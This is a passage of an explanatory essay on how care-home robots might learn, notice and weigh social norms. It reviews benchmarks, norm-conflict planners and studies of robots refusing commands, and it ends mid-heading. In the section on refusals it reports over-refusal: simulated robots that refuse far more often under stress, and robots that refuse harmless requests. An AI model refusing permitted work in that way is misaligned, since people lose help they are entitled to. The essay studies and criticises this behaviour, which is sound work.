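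Vague instructions are probably a more common problem than malicious ones. "You should knock" doesn't specify whether the robot should knock on an open door, whether it should wait for an answer, or what to do if it hears someone fall. Arnold and Scheutz argue that learning the spirit of a norm takes common-sense inference as well as data. It also helps if the teacher knows what the learner perceives. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people taught each other a collecting game by chat or by demonstration. Teaching by chat suffered when teachers had limited access to what the learner saw, but demonstration did not. Language seemed better for conveying subtler concepts, however. A care assistant who explains a rule over the intercom may not realise that the robot can't tell a closed door from one that is slightly open, so she would do better to demonstrate the rule in person.

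Staff can produce a first draft of the norms quickly. In a second study by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 100 people pressed a key to say whether a suggested norm applied to a scene, typically taking between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds. At that speed, one person could check ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions for each of eight rooms in about four minutes, though some would need more thought. People accepted too many prescriptions with this method, including about half of those the researchers had borrowed from other scenes, so several members of staff should check the list.

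The daily corrections take more effort because they interrupt other work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect that people will mostly supervise robots and correct their mistakes rather than teach them directly. A nurse on a busy evening may have no time to comment on a small mistake, which is another reason not to treat silence as approval. Most staff would also be supervisors like Chi and Malle's, whose trust suffered more from the robot's early mistakes.

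## Noticing which norm applies and acting on it

Suppose the care-home robot has a good list of norms from its designers and the staff. It pushes the snack trolley into the dining room at the usual time. The chairs are in rows, there is a framed photograph of a resident who died last week, and her son is giving a speech. If asked whether to offer people biscuits during a memorial, the robot would say no, but it may still roll up to the front row and offer them.

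The robot needs three abilities here. It has to know the norm well enough to state or recognise it when asked, notice without a prompt that the norm applies to the present scene, and comply while busy with something else, in this case a snack round that is already late. Testing the robot only with questions would miss a failure to notice or comply.

People also recognise more norms than they think of unprompted. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, ran photograph surveys like those of Malle, Rosen and colleagues. Of the people who typed what one may do in a library, 84% mentioned reading but only 32% mentioned using computers. A second group, who judged suggested actions one at a time, accepted the library's seven most frequently mentioned permissions 99% of the time. These judgements were easy,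 and nobody had to act on them. Still, a robot on a snack round has to come up with the norms unprompted, as the first group did.

### From the scene to the norm

Malle and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly how a scene activates norms in people, but they describe two ways it could happen. In the first, the agent gathers features of its surroundings until it can conclude that it is probably in a certain context, such as a mealtime, and this conclusion activates all the norms for that context together. In the second, single features activate norms directly. For example, somebody else's phone activates "don't touch it", and a person giving a speech activates "don't interrupt". The agent doesn't have to identify the context, because the features of a context usually occur together and so activate roughly the right set of norms.

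The memorial is a hard case for both accounts. A robot that classifies the context mainly by the room will conclude that it is snack time, since the tables and serving hatch look the same as usual. It will then activate only snack-time norms and get nearly everything wrong.

A better classifier would give more weight to features that differ between the two occasions. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the robot's three o'clock visits coincide with a memorial and the rest are ordinary snack rounds. Chairs stand in rows at 80% of memorials and 2% of snack rounds, so seeing rows multiplies the odds of a memorial by 40 and raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.45. One person speaks while everyone else listens at 70% of memorials and 5% of snack rounds, which multiplies the odds by another 14 and raises the probability to 0.92. This calculation treats the two features as independent, but a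 visiting lecturer would explain both, so the robot should be somewhat less confident.

Single features work better at first. The son's speech activates "don't interrupt" whether the occasion is a memorial or a birthday, and a guest's fall activates the norm of calling for help. But features can activate the wrong norms. The robot should normally clear away used cups. If the family has put the dead woman's mug next to her photograph, it looks like any other used mug, and only the occasion makes it wrong to clear away. Other norms have no obvious trigger. For example, no object in the room would prompt the robot to switch off the cheerful tune it plays on its rounds.

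Malle and colleagues suggest that the two processes could support each other. A few activated norms narrow down the possible contexts, and a guess about the context helps the agent decide what to look for next. The agent can also use the guess to predict further norms, then check them against what other people are doing. If the family has laid out cakes and nobody is touching them, the robot has another reason to think this isn't an ordinary snack time. While it is unsure, it should probably wait at the door, since bringing the biscuits late does little harm.

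### What multimodal models changed

In 2019, Malle and colleagues saw scene understanding as a major obstacle. Programs had become good at classifying objects, but could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing something in a certain place. Checking every possible relation would take far too much computation. They suggested putting robots in places with a limited number of contexts, such as a nursing home, and giving them a list of telltale signs for each context.

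Multimodal models have removed much of this obstacle. A model can describe the rows, the speaker and the audience from a photograph of the dining room, without a programmer listing those relations first. It can still choose the wrong action. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of people interacting. The questions cover seven kinds of norms, including privacy, politeness and proxemics (how much distance people keep). The best model scored 54%, while people scored about 92%. On a subset of 200 verified questions, the best model scored 58% in the version published in July 2025 and 65% in a revised version.

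EgoNormia mostly measures whether a model can recognise the appropriate behaviour in a scene when asked. It also partly tests noticing, because the model has to interpret the video, but the question already indicates that there is something to judge.

The answer options can also make such a test easier than real life. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced one of EgoNormia's options with something another person in the scene was doing, and the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by nearly half. In the paper's own test, from July 2026, a model sees a photograph and chooses what it should do from that viewpoint. If the view is from behind home plate in a baseball game, for example, the model should act as the umpire, not the batter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 66.1%, compared with 94.5% for a person who answered 200 of the 1,000 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3%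 when the right answer was to watch or listen, but only 50.9% when it was to do something.

This kind of error matters in a care home because many norms apply only to people in particular roles. A robot that sees a nurse lifting a resident out of a chair should perhaps bring the walking frame, but it should certainly not start lifting too. Training on more first-person video may not help. It lowered the scores of all five open models that Jung and colleagues tried, possibly because such video usually shows the camera wearer's hands, which let a model answer without working out whose viewpoint it has.

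A model can also choose the right action for the wrong reason. If the robot stays out of the memorial because the door is shut, it will go in as soon as a late guest opens it. *NoRA* (June 2026) uses 1,420 video clips to test whether models can propose actions and link each one to visible facts and reasons. The twelve systems tested often found plausible actions and relevant facts but struggled to connect them correctly.

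### When nobody mentions the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model notices a norm and complies with it. It gives the model an ordinary goal in a simulated scene without stating the norm. The test has 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks. In one task, the model has to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people are already standing in line.

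The model receives a first-person view of the scene and a second image that numbers the objects. It plans with a fixed set of actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone or waiting, and has up to three rounds to finish. In every scene, it could reach the goal by either following or breaking the norm. The scoring depends only on the model's actions, so it gets no credit for explaining that one ought to queue. Pushing in counts as a violation even if the model gets the bear.

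Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then repeated the scenes with a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and again with the exact rule, such as an instruction to use the crosswalk. Compliance rose to 43.9% with the reminder and to 63.8% with the exact rule. A broad reminder contains little new information, so the models must have known many of the norms they had been breaking.

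The compliance figures flatter a model that does very little. In the task about a friend's belongings, for instance, a model complies as long as it takes nothing. The share of trials in which the models both reached the goal and followed the norm is therefore more informative:

| Task | No guidance | Broad reminder | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
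| Approaching a person before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
| Respecting a friend's belongings | 34.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Putting a mop back after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Giving an elderly person priority for a seat | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Keeping out of a private room | 0.7% | 6.0% | 47.3% |
| Asking for directions without interrupting | 56.0% | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| Turning off a running tap | 16.7% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
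| Washing a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Crossing the road at the crosswalk | 27.3% | 24.7% | 29.3% |

The two tasks in which the models never succeeded without guidance both require a step after the main goal is met, either putting the mop back or washing the dish. The models decide when a task is complete, so they may have stopped once the floor was clean. A care-home robot with the same weakness would deliver the tea and leave the empty trolley in the corridor.

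When the task was to ask for directions, giving models the exact rule against interrupting raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they complied and also finished the task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some models presumably obeyed by not asking anyone. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. As guidance went from none to the exact rule, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of all trials, while failures to balance the norm and the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. This sorting is approximate because a language model did it, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 120 labels. But it suggests that many models that noticed the norm still couldn't both comply and finish the task.

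Some of the norms are debatable. In the private-room task, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door. Plenty of people would walk in and get it. The researchers acknowledge that their norms are not culturally universal and that their simulated scenes leave out the noise of real sensors. Newer models have since replaced all three tested, so the gap between reaching goals and following norms may be smaller now.

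### Why a description helped more than a rule book

Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. The first was the five norms that seemed most relevant from a search of NormBank, a database of about 150,000 norms. The second was a description, written by a person, of the important facts but not the rule. For the pickup point, it mentioned that several people were standing in an ordered line. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small model they had trained to suggest a norm based on a scene.

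| Help for Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from the database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the important facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description tripled compliance, although Gemini had to supply the norm itself. The database made little difference. Gemini probably already knew the general norms but had failed to pick out the fact that made one of them relevant. A database search can miss that fact too, because it used the instruction, the visible objects and the location as search terms, and a norm often depends on how things are related. "Four people" and "a counter" could suggest many norms, while "four people lined up at a counter" suggests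 queueing.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database, because the researchers did not check whether the five norms were relevant. The exact rule worked even better than the description, so a search that reliably found the right rule would presumably help a lot. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew which norm applied. For the private room, they told the model to consider whether it should enter even though the door was open, which reveals most of the rule. In a real home, the robot would have to decide by itself which facts to mention.

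NormPredictor attempts this selection automatically. After training on 1,100 computer-generated images, it identified the right norm in 67.3% of test scenes. It was right in 94% of the scenes involving private rooms, but Gemini, given its predictions, reached the goal without breaking the norm in only 16% of those scenes. Supplying the missing norm was therefore not enough to make Gemini act well.

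A care home could put a permanent reminder about manners in the robot's instructions, but this might help less than the reminders in NormAct, which each named the right kind of norm for the scene. For the memorial, it would be easier for a staff member to tell the robot in the morning that the dining room is in use at three.

### Noticing danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test similar abilities in situations involving physical danger. They cover what *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls semantic safety, meaning respect for the many common-sense constraints on acting around people. In the first version, from March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% on questions based on hospital injury reports.

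*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025, with harder questions and new tests using video and images. In one scenario that would be familiar in a care home, a three-year-old visitor has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

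| ASIMOV-2.0 test | Ability it mainly measures | Result, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | knowing | 92.3% on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | knowing | 74% for the top models |
| Recognise the danger in a video | noticing | accuracy gap to the written test of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5 |
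| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | noticing in time | within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point to objects that a stated limit allows the robot to handle | applying a known rule to a scene | models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The drop from text to video suggests that the models failed to detect many dangers in video that they could identify in text. More reasoning before answering generally reduced violations in the last test, though a robot may not have time for it. Smaller, faster models also tended to score lower. The models in the table are now more than a year old.

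In all of these tests, the model answers a question without also having to keep a robot working. Later tests come closer to requiring both. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic on 30 July 2026. This benchmark tests a model that directs a robot by calling other software to carry out movements. The model should refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

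*Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026) tests twelve multimodal models and five models that control a robot arm directly. The models have to act step by step in simulated household scenes, some hazardous and some safe. Without the safe scenes, a model could do well by refusing everything.

We can't learn much about manners from any of this. A robot could have a perfect ASIMOV score and still offer biscuits during a speech, because that wouldn't hurt anyone.

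### Moving among people

A robot can avoid some norms by staying out of conversations or leaving other people's things alone, but it always takes up space, so it can't avoid the norms for sharing it. It needs to know how close it may pass, who goes first through a door and where a queue ends. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, October 2026) points out that a close, fast approach can trigger an involuntary startle response, and that a moving robot may not show whether it will yield.

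The simplest way to give a robot such norms is to program them as distances. The anthropologist Edward Hall estimated in the 1960s that North Americans keep at least about 1.2 metres from people they don't know well. A navigation program can score each possible route, penalize any that comes closer than that, and choose the one with the best score. But a fixed distance ignores context. Nobody can keep 1.2 metres from other people in a narrow corridor, and walking between two people who are talking is rude even if there is plenty of room.

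Robots can also learn from how people walk, for example with inverse reinforcement learning, or ask a multimodal model to interpret the scene. Learning from staff is harder because the robot has a different role. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations with corrections to estimate which movements people expect. The estimate for each movement is proportional to the probability that people would demonstrate it times the probability that nobody would intervene if the robot did it.

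Suppose busy care assistants go through a doorway ahead of an approaching resident 60% of the time and wait 40%. People intervene 70% of the time when the robot goes first and 10% when it waits. Multiplying how often staff take each action by how often the robot can take it without intervention gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for going first and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for waiting. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values give waiting a probability of two thirds, even though staff usually go first.

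Developers commonly score navigation by whether the robot arrives, how long it takes, how often it collides with something and how often it comes too close to people. Such measures can miss a route that was safe but baffling. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore propose a score for predictability, which is the average log-probability per step that people would assign to the robot's route, given its goal:

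predictability = (1/N) × log p(route | goal, context)

Here N is the number of steps. If people would give each step of a calm route a probability of 0.8, the score is about −0.22. If one step in a hundred is a sudden lunge with a probability of 0.05, the score only drops to about −0.25. The resident next to the robot would probably think the score should drop more. The researchers say that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials, and they want evaluations to report rare events as well.

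In NormAct, models failed most tasks that depended on finding the right place, even when given the exact rule. They succeeded in only 32.0% of queue scenes and 29.3% of road crossings, compared with 97.0% of scenes about giving way, where a model only had to speak to the other person before going for the object. Part of the difficulty may come from the available actions, which let a model move to a numbered object but not to a chosen spot on the floor. The models also planned movements without controlling a body, so the results don't measure how well they would steer a trolley around someone's feet.

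Stopping is the most cautious response to people nearby, and models have become better at it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 30 July 2026) reports that Google's new model did better than its predecessor and other leading models on a test of detecting people nearby. The model halted a humanoid robot when someone was close and resumed work once the area was clear. This is sensible in a workshop, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that only avoid people may stop or withdraw too often to do useful work with them. In the care home, a robot that stops in a doorway because a resident is approaching with her walking frame blocks her way. The robot should back up, because otherwise the area won't clear until she does.

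## Conflicts between norms and the refusal of commands

Malle and colleagues use the term "norm conflict" for a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. For example, a robot that backs out of a doorway to let a resident pass may deliver another resident's medication late. Waiting also counts as an action, so the robot can't escape the conflict by standing still.

Some apparent conflicts disappear when the robot finds another option. Suppose the snack line stretches across the corridor and the robot has to get past it with tablets that are due now. Cutting through the line would be rude, but waiting would make the tablets late. If the robot asks "May I come through?", somebody will probably step back, and the robot can cross without breaking a norm. It has to choose between being rude and being late only if nobody hears or moves.

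### Adding up the cost of violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, set out the arithmetic of their temporal-logic planner, which minimises the total penalty for violations. At every time step the robot either keeps each norm or suspends it, and each step of suspension costs the norm's weight, a number for its importance:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t), summed over all steps t

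The number γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less. Since actions can have different outcomes, the robot minimises the expected cost, which weights each outcome by its probability.

In the corridor example, we assign a weight of 2 to the norm against cutting through the line and a weight of 5 to the norm of delivering medicine on time, and we ignore γ. If the robot waits for the line to clear, it will deliver the tablets two steps late.

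| Situation | Cost of crossing | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing takes 3 steps | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 × 2 = 10 | cross |
| Crossing takes 6 steps | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 | wait |
| Crossing takes 3 steps, and the line has an even chance of clearing in time | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | wait |

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and not letting humans get injured 40,000. When the robot found a puddle that could damage it, it let the water evaporate for three steps, for a total penalty of 2.97. When it found broken glass and couldn't warn anyone, it vacuumed up the glass and accepted the damage. The penalty for this was 200, whereas the penalty for ignoring the glass for a single step would have been 5,001, because there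 was a one-in-eight chance that the person would walk in. When it could warn the person, it interrupted their phone call and left the glass where it was, for a total penalty of 103.96.

These are sensible choices, though the researchers picked the weights. The last one also depends on γ, which they set at 0.99. At that value, a floor that stays dirty forever adds only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 to a plan's total. At 0.995 it would add 200, bringing the warning plan's total to about 204, and the robot would damage itself on the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They do it because the total for an endless violation would otherwise be infinite.

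The method also becomes slower as the number of norms grows. Each norm can be on or off at each step, which gives 1,024 combinations for ten norms and over a million for twenty. In practice, the robot would have to plan with a short list of norms that seem relevant, and it could leave out an important one.

### Norms that the robot should not trade

When norms are weighted, any norm can be traded off against others. The vacuum robot assigns a penalty of 100 to a permanently dirty floor and the same penalty to a 1-in-400 chance of injuring someone. It would therefore accept any smaller risk of injury to avoid the dirty floor. A larger weight on injury reduces the acceptable risk, but never to zero.

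One remedy is to rank the norms. A later paper from the same group, *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), gives each rule a priority level as well as a weight. The robot can trade rules off by weight within a level, but satisfying lower-level rules never justifies violating a higher-level one. This is called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words by the first letter before the second. According to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), it is the most common way to set priorities in motion planning.

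Strictly ranking norms can produce results as absurd as weighing them. If delivering medicine on time ranks above not cutting through the line, the robot will hold up the whole line for ten minutes to deliver the medicine one second sooner. If "never injure anyone" ranks first, the robot may never leave its charging station, because a heavy machine moving among frail people always carries some risk. The designer can tell the robot to ignore risks below a threshold, but setting that threshold again means trading safety for usefulness.

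*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks, which allow a partial ranking of rules. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. A care home could rank "don't push residents" above everything else and leave privacy and punctuality unranked relative to each other. The robot may then have two plans, neither of which is better under the rulebook, and need another way to choose, such as asking a nurse.

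Somebody also has to supply the ranking of norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) lists three common rules of thumb, which favour the most specific norm, the most recent one, or the one from the highest authority. These rules can conflict. For example, a care assistant's instruction this morning to go straight through the line is more recent than the manager's rule against it, but the manager has more authority.

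Both weights and strict rankings can miss a fair compromise. Suppose two residents are due their tablets. One plan makes the first wait ten minutes and the second not at all, another does the reverse, and a third makes each wait six minutes. Whatever weights the robot gives the two delays, one of the first two plans has a lower weighted total than the third. A strict ranking also picks one of the first two. The robot could arrive at the third plan by minimising the largest weighted delay instead of the sum.

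### Whether weights hide a moral theory

A further objection is that using numbers commits the robot to a moral theory without any argument for it. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that numerical rewards for outcomes presuppose consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Fixed rules presuppose deontology, which judges acts by whether they conform to certain principles. Philosophers have not settled which theory is correct, or whether every moral theory can be restated in terms of consequences.

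The objection only partly applies to Kasenberg and Scheutz, because they assign costs to breaking norms, and breaking a norm may be wrong regardless of its consequences. But adding up those costs is still a moral position, because it implies that enough small wrongs can outweigh a large one.

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz propose learning the weights from observed behaviour instead of having the designer invent them. Learned weights would be less arbitrary, but they would reflect the trade-offs staff make, including the shortcuts they take on a short-staffed evening.

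Dargasz instead proposes that the robot reason from facts that count for or against an action. "Somebody is drowning" is a reason to attempt a rescue, and "somebody is standing on the bridge" is a reason not to charge across it. The robot derives a duty from each reason, and if the duties conflict, it follows the one with priority. It learns both the reasons and their priorities from a "moral judge", who tells it which reason it overlooked after it makes a mistake.

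Dargasz tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that had learned to put rescue first. One person was drowning, and another was blocking the only bridge. The robot rushed across in all 1,000 runs. When a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the bystander off the bridge and the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed 456 people into the water and made 761 rescues. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 30%, the robot kept the same priorities, pushing 450 people in and making only 413 rescues.

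Dargasz defends the robot's reasoning on the grounds that the judge who taught it didn't know the probabilities, but concedes that people may object more strongly to the priority in the second case. They would be right to, because a robot that compared expected harms could have waited for the bridge to clear once rushing was likely to do more harm than waiting. In a care home, a robot that always prioritizes falls might knock over one resident to reach another who has only sat down on the floor to look for her glasses.

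*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further by splitting the machine into three parts. One derives the permissible kinds of action from reasons, another picks the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks anything impermissible. In the paper's example, an AI therapist first keeps a patient's location private even though she says she is about to hurt herself. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the system adds foreseeable harm as a reason that outranks privacy.

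In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The ranking doesn't cover a conflict between her wish and the duty to report, so both options count as permissible and the second part chooses between them. That part may be an ordinary neural network, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The component that the design was meant to constrain therefore makes the hardest decision. Jahn and colleagues have built two prototypes and leave a full evaluation to later work.

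Reasons seem better than weights for deciding what the robot should prioritize, because staff and residents can argue about reasons. A robot that uses reasons still needs estimates of how likely a fall or a collision is, and some way for those estimates to change its priorities.

### What duration leaves out

Summing over time works for a blocked corridor, where each extra minute adds inconvenience, but it works poorly for other violations. Telling a visitor about a resident's diagnosis takes two seconds, but the resident can't undo the disclosure. A half-hour delay may be harmless for one medicine and dangerous for another.

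The result also depends on how long the designer makes each time step. If steps last five seconds instead of ten, the penalties for crossing and lateness both double, while the penalty for an indiscretion that fits into a single step stays the same. The indiscretion then counts half as much relative to the other two violations, even though the weights have not changed.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* counts the cases in which a rule is violated rather than the number of steps. In the corridor, the robot might cut in front of four residents to spare one a delay. Crossing then carries a penalty of 2 × 4 = 8 and waiting a penalty of 5 × 1 = 5, so the robot waits, whereas under the original calculation it crossed. Rulebooks let the designer choose a separate measure for each rule, such as how far a car exceeds the speed limit as well as for how long. This is the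 better solution, but it takes more work because the designer has to decide for every norm what makes one violation worse than another.

### Commands that a robot should refuse

Staff expect a robot to do as they ask, so a bad command creates a norm conflict of its own. Gephardt Daily's *‘I’m Sorry, I Can’t Do That’* lists five conditions that the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz want a robot to check before it accepts a command:

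1. It knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do it.
5. Doing it violates no norm.

People may trust a robot more when it refuses a command that conflicts with a safety rule. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers from two US Navy centres to compare two fictional warehouse robots. A remote worker told each robot to put a pallet in a spot that turned out to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot obeyed, while the other refused and cited safety regulations. Participants rated the disobedient robot more trustworthy (3.75 against 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 5) but slightly less predictable. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also cite a 2023 study by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which people thought better of care robots that refused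 to give medicine without the patient's consent.

The robot in the warehouse was right to refuse, and the worker would presumably have agreed if she had seen the exit. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test robots that refuse harmless commands or miss real hazards, and they suspect that such errors could reduce trust in a robot more than plain obedience would. People in a care home would soon stop using a robot that kept refusing to fetch a cardigan because the wardrobe might be private.

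*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) measures both kinds of error with a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. A robot receives commands from a simulated partner, along with a noisy estimate of each command's risk and signals of the partner's trust and mood. It can obey, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the robot's risk estimate.

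The researchers trained robots with four versions of a common reinforcement learning method. They tested the robots first with the types of partner used in training, then under stress, with unfamiliar partners and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates. Harmful obedience is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that led to harm. Each cell in the table gives the normal result, then the result under stress.

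| Version | Harmful obedience | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7%, 9.9% | 14.2, 27.9 | 0.94, 0.46 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 1.9%, 11.4% | 16.6, 25.5 | 0.97, 0.56 |
| With unsafe actions blocked | 1.3%, 8.3% | 15.6, 31.2 | 0.99, 0.58 |
| With a limit on violations | 1.5%, 8.9% | 16.9, 30.1 | 0.97, 0.46 |

For comparison, a robot that obeyed every command did harm on 70.2% of risky commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold did harm on 25.8%. Blocking unsafe actions worked best, but it did not eliminate harmful obedience, as the paper's abstract says. Under stress, all four versions refused far more often and still did more harm, so the extra refusals can't all have been of harmful commands.

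The robot did much better when it could ask clarifying questions or propose alternatives, rather than only obey or refuse. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed these options from the standard version, harmful obedience under normal conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which falls when a robot refuses without cause or fails to refuse with cause, dropped from 0.81 to 0.46. A care-home robot that isn't sure whether a resident may have sugar in her tea should therefore take a few seconds to ask.

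The trust figures are weaker evidence. They can't show that explanations preserve trust, because the formula that produces them adds trust whenever the robot explains a refusal. The researchers based the formula on a survey of 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, who read about clearly risky commands. Participants rated their trust at 2.84 out of 7 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused with a safer suggestion. Nobody saw a plain refusal, so the high ratings may be due mostly to the refusal itself and not its wording. The simulation's standard for a justified refusal also shifts with the partner's trust and mood, although a partner's good mood doesn't make it safer to carry a hot drink past a toddler.

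### Giving the right reason

Sometimes a robot should not carry out a command and couldn't do so anyway. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied which reason people want the robot to give in such cases. They showed 97 Americans videos in which someone asks a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. They varied the movement to change how hard the task is for the robot, and the cup's contents to change how wrong it is.

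Each participant saw three of the nine combinations. After each one, they watched four refusals and chose the best, which gave 291 choices:

| Reason in the refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably or possibly fail | 126 | 43% |
| None, only "I cannot do that" | 20 | 7% |
| The robot would probably or possibly fail | 13 | 4% |

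Almost 90% of choices included the norm, and the pattern hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the movement. One participant who preferred the norm alone wrote that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Participants who wanted both reasons often said that people should know the robot's limits, or that mentioning them would discourage the person from asking again.

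Most people thought even the request with the empty cup was wrong, rating it 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the result may not apply to small matters such as biscuits. The researchers had also told participants beforehand what the robot could do, so participants already knew about its inability. The researchers asked which answer people preferred, but did not test what people would come to believe after hearing only one of the reasons.

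The reason a robot gives for refusing a command can affect what people do next. Suppose a visitor asks a care-home robot to fetch painkillers from the medicine cabinet. Only nurses may open the cabinet, and its handle is also too stiff for the robot's gripper. If the robot mentions only the handle, the visitor may conclude that the request is acceptable and open the cabinet herself. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Jackson and Williams, who found that robots can unintentionally weaken people's moral norms.

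If the robot mentions only the rule, it misleads people about what it can do. A nurse who overhears might reasonably think the robot could open the cabinet with permission. In an emergency, she might give permission, send the robot for the medicine and lose several minutes before she finds out that it cannot work the handle.

Giving both reasons avoids these mistakes, but it takes longer, and Hanson and colleagues note that it can make a serious wrong sound like one problem among several. They recommend that a robot always mention the norm and add its inability only in some cases. It would be sensible to add it when someone present might later rely on the ability the robot lacks. The wording matters too, since "I can't do that" could mean either that the robot is unable or that it isn't allowed. A robot that checked Briggs and Scheutz's five conditions in order and reported the first failure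 would tell the visitor about the handle and never mention the rule.

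## Whether robots should follow human norms, and whose

When a robot cites a norm as its reason for refusing a command, its builders have assumed that the norm is worth following. The usual argument for this assumption is short:

1. Communities cannot function without norms.
2. A robot that works among people joins their community.
3. Whoever joins a community must follow its norms.
4. So the robot must follow the norms of the people it works among.

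The first premise is the easiest to defend. Norms let people predict one another's behaviour, so a resident with a walking frame can walk to the snack trolley without hurrying. But the premise only shows that a community needs some norms, and the care home could do without its rule about who gets biscuits first.

The second premise is less clear. A lift also works among the residents, and nobody thinks of it as a member of the home. By Malle and colleagues' definition, members of a community make demands of one another, and few residents would accept demands from a robot. But the argument doesn't require the robot to be a member. A robot takes up space, passes through lines of people and handles their belongings, so it can disrupt the same arrangements as a person, and that is reason enough to want it to fit in.

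The third premise is too strong, because people sometimes ought to break the norms of their own community. A weaker, more plausible version is that the robot should follow a norm unless there is a good enough reason not to. People can still disagree about what counts as a good enough reason and who decides.

### The objection that norms can be bad

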